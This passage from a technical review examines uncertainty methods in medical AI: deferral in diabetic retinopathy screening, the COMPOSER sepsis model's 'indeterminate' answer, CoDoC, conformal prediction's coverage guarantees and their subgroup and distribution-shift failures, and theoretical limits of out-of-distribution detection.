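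The score also picked out patients whom a doctor might find difficult. At one threshold, people with one healthy eye and one diseased eye accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but only about 8% of the rest, although the network saw only one eye at a time.

The uncertainty score was much less useful for detecting images unlike the training data. When Leibig and colleagues gave the networks everyday photographs of objects and animals, the scores overlapped with those for real retinal images. Messidor images, which came from a different source than the training images, had lower uncertainty on average than test images from the same source. The 2017 result therefore supports referring ambiguous cases to clinicians, but gives little support for using the same score to catch unfamiliar ones.

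On familiar patients, the probability from a single ordinary run identified errors nearly as well as repeated predictions did. When Band and colleagues referred half the images, their ordinary network's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 95.9%, which means that the referred half held about 82% of its errors. The share for their dropout network, which makes repeated predictions, was 86%. This casts doubt on Leibig and colleagues' earlier conclusion that repeated predictions were necessary, which they drew because the single-run probability did worse than random referral in one of their tests.

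The benchmark's main contribution was to test selective prediction on images that differed from the training data. In one test, Band and colleagues trained the networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe disease, so every error was a missed severe case. The dropout network reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. This supports deferral, but three methods, including the ordinary network, assigned low uncertainty to many of the cases they missed, and a clinic using them would have sent those patients home.

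The other test used 2,929 images from India, from different patients and different cameras. Without any referral, the dropout network's AUROC was 0.940 on the Indian images and 0.914 on the American ones. But when Band and colleagues referred the most uncertain half of the Indian images, its AUROC fell to 0.874, and when they referred 70%, it fell to 0.653. The AUROC dropped at 50% referral for nine of the twelve methods they tried.

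Accuracy did rise for all twelve, which seems contradictory. The likely explanation is that referral removes images with middling predicted risks and leaves those with risks near 0 or 1. A diseased eye with a risk near 0 is then ranked among the healthy ones, and even a few such eyes make the ranking much worse.

Referring half the Indian images raised the dropout network's accuracy on the rest only slightly, from 86.8% to 88.1%. Per 1,000 images, the network would make about 132 errors, and the referred half would contain 72 of them. A random half would contain 66 on average. On the American images, the same network and score had put 86% of the errors in the referred half, compared with 55% on the Indian images.

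Some methods held up much better. One was an ensemble whose networks have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Referring half the Indian images raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 93.7%, so the referred half contained about three-quarters of its errors. But a developer who chose a method on American data would have had little reason to pick this ensemble. Its AUROC there was 0.854, among the lowest of the twelve, and the dropout networks did best at every referral rate. From the error curve for held-out American patients, the developer would have expected 97.4% accuracy at 50% referral, but the Indian clinic would have got 88.1%.

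All of this work is retrospective. The researchers knew every diagnosis, no specialist read the referred images as part of the experiment, and no patient's care changed.

### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

Unlike the eye-screening networks, COMPOSER, a model for the early prediction of sepsis, has been used on patients in a hospital system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save lives, but models that predict sepsis tend to raise many false alarms. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed COMPOSER to withhold its prediction when a patient's record looks too unfamiliar (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

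COMPOSER makes a prediction every hour from routine measurements. It gives less weight to old measurements and compresses the record into a short vector of features, $h$. Before it computes any risk, it compares $h$ with two reference sets from the training data, one from hours before sepsis and one from patients without it. Each vector gets a score for how poorly it matches the others in a set, based on the angles between them:

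$$\eta(h) = -\sum_{j}\frac{h\cdot h_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

For each of the two reference sets, COMPOSER then calculates the share of examples that match the set no better than the new patient does. If 30 of a set's 1,000 examples match it no better, the share is 0.03. If the share is above 0.05 for at least one set, the model predicts the patient's risk of sepsis. Otherwise, it returns "indeterminate".

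Unlike the method Leibig and colleagues used, COMPOSER withholds an answer because the record is unusual, regardless of the predicted risk. A patient whose risk is right at the alarm threshold still gets an answer if her record looks ordinary. Shashikumar and colleagues chose the training patients for the reference sets by how complete their records were and how well the model predicted them, with more weight on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms. An incomplete record may therefore count as unfamiliar even if similar records were common at the training hospitals.

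COMPOSER was trained and tested on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two US academic centres. It withheld an answer for 14% to 25% of hours, depending on the patient group. In intensive care, it withheld an answer for roughly a quarter of the hours when sepsis was not approaching and about 13% of the hours when it was. In the median group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no answer for any relevant hour.

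In the intensive care units of a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network with the same inputs. For a unit with 20 beds, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. But the share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network, which is difficult to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms.

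It's also unclear how much of the drop in false alarms came from abstaining. The simpler network lacked both COMPOSER's "indeterminate" answer and its way of handling old measurements. That network raised an alarm in about 33% of the hours without sepsis, and COMPOSER in about 9%. Since COMPOSER withheld a prediction in only about a quarter of those hours, abstention could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of the withheld predictions would have been false alarms. A fair test would run COMPOSER twice on the same records, once with the reference sets and once without them.

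Few medical models get beyond tests on past records, according to the editorial *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, but UC San Diego Health began using this one in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the model was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after.

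In the later period, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), using a statistical model that accounted for the season, the number of patients, their age and how ill they were. The difference corresponds to 22 deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, against an expected 48.4%.

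The mortality estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. At the actual mortality rate before COMPOSER, 10.3%, the later period would have had only about nine more deaths. The rest of the benefit comes from the estimate that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER. The drop was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise patients and had no comparison group from the same months, and that the launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis.

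Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study doesn't show that abstention contributed, because no department used the same model without it. The alert also came with staff training, and followed months in which physicians reviewed the model's output and developers adjusted it. Boussina and colleagues favour the explanation that nurses told doctors about more than half of the alerts immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. If they are right, the benefit came from the alerts COMPOSER raised rather than from its abstentions.

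Abstention may plausibly still have helped indirectly by keeping alerts few enough for nurses to take seriously, but this has not been tested. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only about 6% of them without giving a response. The study also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who are the most likely to benefit from fewer false alarms, for instance by avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

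COMPOSER may not have handed its doubtful cases to clinicians in the way supporters of deferral intend. Nurses got a message when a patient's risk score passed the threshold, but Boussina and colleagues describe no message for indeterminate patients, who presumably looked the same to nurses as low-risk patients. Shashikumar and colleagues had already conceded that it was not obvious how users should treat the two groups differently. They suggested separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data was missing. The software could then, for example, recommend more laboratory tests, which would be much closer to what a senior colleague does when asked for help.

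### Choosing between the model and the clinician

An uncertainty threshold doesn't account for how accurate the clinician is, which is why handing over the extra 200 images in the worked example made results slightly worse. Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to factor the clinician's accuracy into the decision to defer.

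According to Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer*, CoDoC is an add-on that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It learns from past cases how accurate the model and the clinicians were at different levels of the model's confidence score. For example, if the model was right on 70% of mammograms with a cancer score between 0.4 and 0.6 and radiologists were right on 85%, CoDoC would defer new mammograms in that range to radiologists. If the model was right 99.5% of the time for scores below 0.1 and radiologists 99%, CoDoC would accept the model's answer there. If radiologists were more accurate in some range of high scores, CoDoC would defer those cases too, whereas a simple uncertainty threshold would accept the model's answer.

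Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested CoDoC on breast cancer screening and tuberculosis in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. In the UK screening programme, which supplied some of the data, two readers assess each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also used two US mammography datasets and diagnostic models from several makers. They report that CoDoC was more accurate for both diseases than either the clinicians or the model alone.

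This looks like the strongest result for deferral because it also counts errors on the deferred cases, but it comes from a simulation. Google DeepMind describes the setting as hypothetical, and the researchers used de-identified records of cases that clinicians had already read. When CoDoC "deferred" a mammogram, the simulation used the opinion from the original reading. Those original readers saw the normal mix of cases, mostly healthy women. Readers who see only the deferred cases would get fewer and harder ones, and only a prospective trial could measure whether they would read them more carefully or recall more women for further tests.

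CoDoC shares a weakness with the eye-screening networks. It uses the model's confidence score to decide when to defer, so it would usually accept a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar image. The deferral rule it learns is also specific to the model and the clinicians in the past cases. A hospital with less experienced readers might need to defer less, and it would have to collect its own readings and confirmed diagnoses to find out.

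### Recent calls for alerts

Authors in several specialties still ask for this kind of warning, and in one case clinicians asked for it. In *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sorts tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into low and high risk from CT scans. The disease is rare and they had only 132 patients. Their radiologists wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient when the hospital could not enlarge the data set.

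van Daalen and colleagues answer with a score based on distance. To check a prediction of high risk, they measure the distance $D$ from the new patient to the nearest high-risk patient in the training data, and the distance $a$ to the nearest low-risk one. The uncertainty is

$$U = D \times \frac{D}{a}$$

A patient at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest high-risk case and 0.1 from the nearest low-risk case scores 0.4, a sensible warning because she looks more like the low-risk group. But a patient at a distance of 1 from the nearest high-risk case and 10 from the nearest low-risk one scores only 0.1, although nobody in the training data resembles her. The researchers acknowledge that their simple score can miss outliers like her, and they offer it as an illustration. They suggest showing the result as a traffic light that each clinic can adjust, because they worry that doctors would treat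 a single number as a magic cutoff. A red light might lead to a biopsy, a second opinion or, for a slow-growing disease, monitoring.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, call for "input boundary alerts", which would warn a clinician when a patient's values fall outside the ranges in the training data. One of their examples is a fracture detector trained on patients of mixed ages. Its specificity fell sharply on X-rays of children, whose wrists have growth plates. An alert might have prompted someone to check these predictions.

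Toma and Yusupov did not test such alerts, and the simplest version, which flags any value outside the range of the training data, would raise many false alarms. With 1,000 patients in the training data, a new patient from the same population has a 0.2% chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any one measurement. With 100 unrelated measurements, about 18% of such patients would set off an alert. The alert would also miss a patient whose values are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. Toma and Yusupov also worry that if selective prediction leaves all the routine cases to software, clinicians will see only the hardest ones and may lose their skills.

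In radiotherapy, a model can defer to clinicians on part of a prediction. Software now draws the outlines of tumours and organs that guide the radiation beam, and clinicians correct them. Korreman and Ren (2025), in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, want the software to map where each outline is doubtful, so that a clinician can concentrate on one edge of a tumour instead of redrawing all of it. They also want it to flag whole cases for quality checks.

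Korreman and Ren acknowledge that some errors will not show up on the map and that too many coloured regions could overwhelm the person reading it. They also ask who is responsible if a clinician overlooks a flag or the software fails to raise one, and whether hospitals should keep the map and the clinician's response in the medical record. They want trials to test whether patients benefit.

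## The case for conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

A threshold on an uncertainty score does not guarantee accuracy on new patients. A developer can pick one that gives 97% accuracy on past patients and still get 88% on new ones, as Band and colleagues found with the eye images from India. Supporters of conformal prediction want to offer clinicians and regulators a provable error rate instead. The software returns a set of possible diagnoses for each patient. Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis, and the method guarantees that it reaches a chosen level, such as 90%.

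*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) makes this case for pathology. The guarantee applies to any model and requires little extra computation, and a hospital can choose a stricter error rate where mistakes do more harm. Once the hospital knows the diagnoses, it can easily audit the guarantee by counting how often the prediction sets contained them, so coverage would fit well into the kind of contract Kelly proposes.

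### How split conformal prediction works

Split conformal prediction, a simple and widely used version, starts with a trained model and $n$ held-out patients with known diagnoses, the calibration patients.

1. The developers choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is large when diagnosis $y$ fits record $x$ poorly. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives to $y$.
2. They compute this score for each calibration patient, using the patient's true diagnosis.
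3. They choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new patient, the software tries every diagnosis and keeps those that score no higher than the cut-off:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration patients and a 10% error rate, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A breathless patient with 62% for pneumonia, 33% for heart failure and 5% for a clot gets the set "pneumonia or heart failure". For a patient with 96% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

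The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration patients and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score for her true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If it is among the 90 smallest, it lies below the cut-off and her prediction set includes that diagnosis. This happens with probability 90 in 100, or $k/(n+1)$ in general, and ties between scores can only raise it. COMPOSER, the sepsis model, uses a similar ranking to decide whether a record is too unusual for it to give an answer.

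The proof does not assume that the model is good. Even a useless model reaches 90% coverage, but its sets include nearly every diagnosis. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found a milder form of this problem in cervical cell samples, where the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration groups a hospital might have drawn. *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* gives the distribution of coverage for a single group. With 99 patients, that distribution is Beta(90, 10), so a hospital's coverage would usually fall between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

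In a test for a tumour, coverage counts an answer of "either" (tumour or no tumour) as correct, so a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that nine in ten definite answers are right. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) explains this problem. Suppose the test gives a correct single answer to 80% of patients, "either" to 10% and a wrong single answer to 10%. Its coverage is 90%. A test that answers "either" for 90% of patients and is wrong about the other 10% also has 90% coverage, although every definite answer it gives is false. In practice, models tend to be more accurate on the cases where they give a single answer than on the rest, as they were on the skin-lesion images that Mehrtens and colleagues tested, but conformal prediction does not control that accuracy. For selective prediction they recommend another procedure, which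 sets a confidence threshold so that accuracy among the answered cases reaches a chosen level with high probability.

### Prostate biopsies and lung tumours

Olsson and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a model that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. They trained the model on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated on 837 others, and set the error rate at 0.1%. If a biopsy's prediction set contained both "benign" and "cancer", they counted it as flagged for a pathologist.

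| Test biopsies | Errors by the model alone | Errors with conformal prediction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 | 1 | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare kinds of tissue | 44 | 3 | 143 (80%) |

The fall from 14 errors to one doesn't count any mistakes pathologists would make on the 175 flagged biopsies. At the 2% error rate that Olsson and colleagues cite for pathologists, they would make three or four, and probably more because these cases are harder. The total would still be well below 14, but the 14 errors come from a model that answers every case. The conformal score here is the model's own probability, so sending pathologists the 175 biopsies the model was least confident about might have caught much the same errors without conformal prediction.

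The guarantee is also weaker than a 0.1% error rate. Olsson and colleagues set separate cut-offs for benign and cancerous tissue, and only 366 of the calibration biopsies contained cancer. By the ranking argument, a cut-off based on 366 scores cannot guarantee an error rate below 1 in 367, or about 0.27%, unless the software includes "cancer" in every prediction set. The system missed one of 354 cancers, or about 0.28%, which is consistent with this limit. To guarantee 0.1%, they would have needed at least 999 calibration biopsies of each kind.

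Sets are more informative when there are more than two possible answers. Olsson and colleagues also had the system grade cancers from 1 to 5, a task on which specialists often disagree. They compared its sets with the grades that 23 specialists had given to 87 biopsies. At a target of 80%, the sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes, and sets with more than one grade typically had two. A set such as "grade 2 or 3" gives a clinician more information than a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

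On the rare tissue, all 143 flags were prediction sets containing both answers. Olsson and colleagues say that an empty set typically means a case is very different from the training data, but none of these biopsies produced one. A pathologist would have known to look again, but could not have told from the flags whether the tissue was an unfamiliar kind or the case was an ordinary close call.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more elaborate system for telling apart the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer. It combines conformal prediction with a network whose internal features preserve distances between images, and with a filter that discards uninformative parts of each slide. With a 95% target, the system abstained on about 15 patients and made fewer than four errors, compared with 14 errors for the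 original network.

Conformal prediction probably accounts for about half of that improvement. Judging by the accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues report, the test group had about 90 patients, and the better features and the filter alone would have cut the errors to about nine. With a 99% target and no filter, the error rate among single answers fell from about one in eight to 1.9%. This rate can exceed 1% without breaking the guarantee, because the 1% applies to all patients, including those whose answer included both types, which could not count as an error.

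### What an average can hide

Coverage of 92% in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the remaining tenth still averages 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with a range that should be right 95% of the time. If patients under 25 made up 5% of the clinic, every range they received could be wrong and the clinic could still meet its target overall.

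A patient would want a guarantee for people exactly like her, meaning coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ given her record $x$. Barber and colleagues explain why no method can usefully provide this without assumptions about the data. If the record includes continuous measurements, no earlier patient had exactly the same one. Outcomes for patients with exactly her values could in principle be unlike those of patients with similar values, and no finite amount of data can rule that out. A method that guarantees coverage even in that case can only give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

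Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to cover 99.5% of all patients. Even if the 0.5% who are missed all fall in a single group with a tenth of the patients, that group still has 95% coverage. But every patient then gets a range wide enough for 99.5% coverage. They prove that no method can do substantially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients that nobody would think to name.

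A method can still achieve approximate coverage for individual patients if it has enough data and outcomes change smoothly from one patient to similar ones. It can also guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups that the developers name in advance.

### A separate cut-off for each group

The simplest way to do that is to calibrate separately in each group, so that men and women, for example, have their own cut-offs. The ranking argument then applies within each group. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu et al., 2021) applied this method to skin lesions, grouped by skin type, and concluded that separate cut-offs described each group's uncertainty better than a single one when the groups' data differed.

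Guaranteeing coverage for each patient group takes more data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration patients in each group, because with fewer the formula requires a score larger than any in the list. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, or 760 patients if they were spread evenly, which they won't be. If the smallest combination makes up 0.5% of patients, the hospital would need about 3,800 diagnosed patients to find 19 in that group. Even then, one calibration group of 19 in 20 would give coverage below about 85%. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a developer with that much extra data might do better to use it to improve the model.

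Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested both approaches on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Their models predict brain and cognitive measurements up to four years after a single visit, and conformal prediction puts a band around each forecast. These are results from one cohort of 400 people, with a target of 90%:

| Group | Test visits | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-offs | Separate cut-offs with repairs |
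|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Non-White participants | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| More severe dementia | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

The single cut-off fails people with more severe dementia because the model's errors are larger for them, and more calibration data would not change that. Separate cut-offs for each group should help, but they did worse in the smallest groups. A group's cut-off typically rested on only about 17 calibration visits, and on far fewer in the smallest groups. Zhong and colleagues fixed this by reusing data across rounds of testing, which raised the typical number to about 78, and by never letting a group's cut-off fall below the single one. The band for people with more severe dementia then became about twice as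 wide.

They report that population-wide bands fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and error rate. That count seems to include failures of the separate cut-offs, since elsewhere they say that the single cut-off fell short for 44% of high-risk groups and separate cut-offs for 71%. Many of the groups are also tiny. The 82.5% in the table is 33 out of 40 visits, and 40 is too few to rule out true coverage of 90%. The averages are more convincing, with groups at high genetic or clinical risk falling short by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) under a single cut-off. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race met the target on average, although people over 80 did not.

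Coverage is also uneven in other medical data. In the skin-lesion images of Mehrtens and colleagues, coverage was higher than promised for ordinary moles and lower for every other class, including melanoma, the one a doctor would least want to miss. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% coverage overall on chest X-rays, but 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports shortfalls in several clinical groups in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Tailoring the cut-off to each patient sometimes helped there, but often gave much larger sets that varied from one split of the data to the next.

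*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), by contrast, found fairly stable coverage across age, sex and lesion type in images of skin and mouth lesions. It attributes this to the method making no assumptions about the distribution of the data. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only on average across patients, not within each group. The stability more likely comes from the particular images and model, so a hospital would have to check it again on its own patients.

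### At a new hospital

Exchangeability fails when new patients come from a different population than the calibration patients, which is the situation the safeguard is supposed to handle. Olsson and colleagues found that error rates exceeded the tolerated level when slides came from a new scanner or another laboratory. A statistical test detected the change of scanner with only 49 biopsies, and the two outside laboratories with 10 and 12. Conformal prediction is therefore a promising way to detect problems across a whole site, but detecting them does not restore the guarantee for patients already seen.

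Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below target on lymph-node slides from two clinics that had supplied no training data. It also fell when they kept the images and changed only the proportion that contained tumour. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. Similarly, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 90.2%, against a target of 90%, after recalibration on 1,000 images from an outside collection.

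*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, the 2026 stress test of kidney-disease models, reports the worst failure. With a target of 90%, the five models had coverage of 80% to 98% on patients from their original data and 21% to 25% on the Boston patients. Two of the models gave nearly every Boston patient a single, definite answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Coverage was close to 23.7%, the share of Boston patients who had the disease, so these models probably labelled almost everyone as diseased.

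A third model, which used boosted decision trees, returned an empty set for about half the patients. An empty set counts as a coverage failure, but it would at least have warned a clinician.

The test was small and artificial. It used 97 patients, 23 with the disease, from a demonstration sample that the database's publisher offers for workshops and software development. The calibration group had only 60 patients, and the Boston records lacked several of the models' inputs. The author presents the result as an illustration of what a shift can do, and the 21% figure is not a forecast of coverage at any particular hospital.

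Conformal prediction can also fail when the data include cases the model was never meant to read. Zhang and colleagues mixed their lung-cancer slides with an equal number of such cases, and coverage fell to 47.7% against a target of 95%. A drop to about half the target is expected if none of the model's possible answers was right for the added slides. Screening out the added slides first raised coverage to 93.1%, but a screen that caught 98% of them also rejected 13.1% of the proper slides. Widening the prediction sets to allow for slides the screen misses brought coverage close to 95%. With screening, the guarantee depends partly on an out-of-distribution detector, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its threshold may not work as well on kinds of slides they did not anticipate.

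### Reweighting the calibration patients

If a hospital has records from its own patients but no diagnoses yet, it can try to correct for the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration patient a weight equal to how much more common such records are at the new hospital:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of records among calibration patients and $q$ is the distribution at the new hospital. The cut-off becomes the score at which the calibration patients' cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's.

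Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration patients are over 65, but 60% of patients at the new hospital are. Each older calibration patient then counts as about three people and each younger one as about half a person. If the model is worse on older patients, the cut-off rises and the sets get larger. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this correction reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, the 99 patients give an effective sample of about 50, so actual coverage will vary more around its target.

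For a very unfamiliar patient, the method returns every possible diagnosis, which amounts to abstaining and is a sensible result. This happens when the calibration patients account for less than 90% of the total weight. If their weights add up to 99, for example, it happens when the new patient's weight is above 11.

This requires accurate weights. A developer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart, but the estimates become unstable where the populations hardly overlap, as in the Boston and eICU data. Records that never occur among the calibration patients have no finite weight. The method also assumes that the outcome depends on the record in the same way at both hospitals, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) states. If the new hospital treats its patients differently, or its laboratory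 uses the same name for a different measurement, patients with identical records may have different risks at the two hospitals, and no weighting of the records can correct for that difference.

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested the weighting correction on a model that classifies pancreatic tumours by subtype. In patients from a different cohort, coverage was 84.7% with or without the weights, against a target of 95%. The weights may have been poor, or the relationship between the measurements and the subtype may have differed between cohorts. To find out which, a hospital would need patients with known diagnoses, and with a few hundred of them it could recalibrate instead.

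## The case that detecting unfamiliar patients is the wrong safeguard

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when patients come from a new population, so a hospital that relies on it still needs a way to notice the change, and an OOD detector is the obvious candidate. Sceptics argue that a model trained only on familiar patients is a poor basis for such a detector, however carefully developers build it. Much of their case rests on theorems, so its strength depends partly on whether hospital data meet the theorems' conditions.

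### Why confidence grows far from the data

Take a model with a single measurement $x$. It computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds of disease, as $2x-1$, which gives the probability

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)}}$$

The logit is 1 at $x=1$, giving a probability of 0.73, and 19 at $x=10$, giving a probability about six billionths below 1. If every training patient had a value between 0 and 2, the training data provide no evidence about a value of 10, yet the model's prediction there is far more confident than for any of those patients. A misplaced decimal point that changed 1 to 10 would raise the predicted probability from 0.73 to almost 1.

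This happens because a straight line keeps rising. Many neural networks behave the same way far from their data, because they consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Here is the logit of a tiny network with two such units:

$$f(x)=-1+3\max(0,\,x-1)-\max(0,\,x-2)$$

It is flat up to $x=1$, rises by 3 per unit from $x=1$ to $x=2$, and rises by 2 per unit after that, reaching 18 at $x=10$.

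With many inputs, the units divide the space of possible records into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class's logit is a linear function of the record. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to show that when all the values in a record are multiplied by a growing factor, the record eventually enters one region and stays there. The gap between the leading logit and the others then grows without limit, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

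The result holds for almost every starting record, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Changing the last term of the small network to $-3\max(0,x-2)$ would break that condition, and the probability would stay at 0.88 for every $x$ above 2. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine such an exact cancellation in a normally trained network. They add that rescaling the probabilities or rejecting low-confidence cases would not catch these inputs, because the network's confidence in them is high.

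*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) considers a case closer to a hospital error, in which one measurement grows and the others stay the same. It proves that the highest class probability, the entropy, the variance across networks and the mutual information all settle at fixed values. The proof covers single networks, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and it requires every logit to depend at least slightly on every measurement in the region where the record ends up. Past some point, a record can become more extreme without changing its uncertainty score, even if that score measures disagreement between networks.

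That fixed value may be low or high. Suppose three networks have all learned that a higher blood lactate goes with a higher risk of death. As lactate grows, all three predictions approach 1 and their disagreement approaches zero. If one network's prediction falls toward 0 instead, the standard deviation settles at 0.47, the largest that three networks can produce. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. That seems right, but a score that settles at a high value would still flag the input, and they accept that an ensemble with varied enough members could sometimes succeed.

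These results concern extreme values, which limits their relevance to a hospital ward. A simple range check would catch many tenfold errors before they reached the model. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not directly apply to scans. The proof by Ulmer and Cinà does not cover categories such as sex or diagnosis code. Neither theorem covers a patient with a new disease whose values are all within the usual range. They do show that nothing in ordinary training makes a network less confident as patients become less familiar.

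### Why density models can rate strange records as likely

Density models, which estimate directly how common a record is, do not reliably avoid the problem. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes several findings in which deep density models failed to separate training data from unfamiliar data, and sometimes rated the unfamiliar data as more likely.

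They suspect that the cause is a gap between the most probable record and a typical one. The 588 features that Ulmer and colleagues computed for each intensive-care stay can illustrate this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the features are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The density then depends only on a sum of squares:

$$\log \hat p(x)=\text{constant}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{588}x_i^2$$

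For real patients the sum is about 588, give or take 34, because each feature contributes 1 on average. A record with every value exactly average has a sum of zero, so its density is about $10^{128}$ times that of a typical patient, even though nobody is average in everything. Hospital software could easily produce such a record by filling gaps with averages from the training data. A patient with no measurements at all would then be rated as familiar as possible.

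Nalisnick and colleagues propose flagging records with unusually high or unusually low density. Their test would catch the all-average record. But if a record has one value 24 standard deviations from the mean and 587 average ones, its squared deviations sum to 576, so in this example it would pass. They also report failures of their method, and its results on the same pair of data sets varied drastically with the type of density model.

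Density also depends on the scale of measurement, so the developer's choice of scale affects which patients get flagged. Suppose the logarithm of a laboratory value follows a standard bell curve. A model fitted to the logarithms gives values of 0.37 and 2.7 the same density, because they are equally far from the middle of the curve. A model fitted to the original values gives the lower one a density about seven times as high.

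### Why no detector can cover every unfamiliar patient

Even a better detector might not avoid all these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that learn only from familiar examples and are then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They called detection learnable if, with enough training examples, an algorithm's error comes as close as we like to the best achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations on an agreed list. They proved that no algorithm can do this when the list contains every possible pair.

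The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar patients can have the same records. Suppose a certain record is equally common among Boston patients and among the unfamiliar patients who will arrive later. The best policy is to accept the record if fewer than half of all future patients are unfamiliar and to flag it if more than half are. The Boston data contain no information about that share or about which records the two populations have in common.

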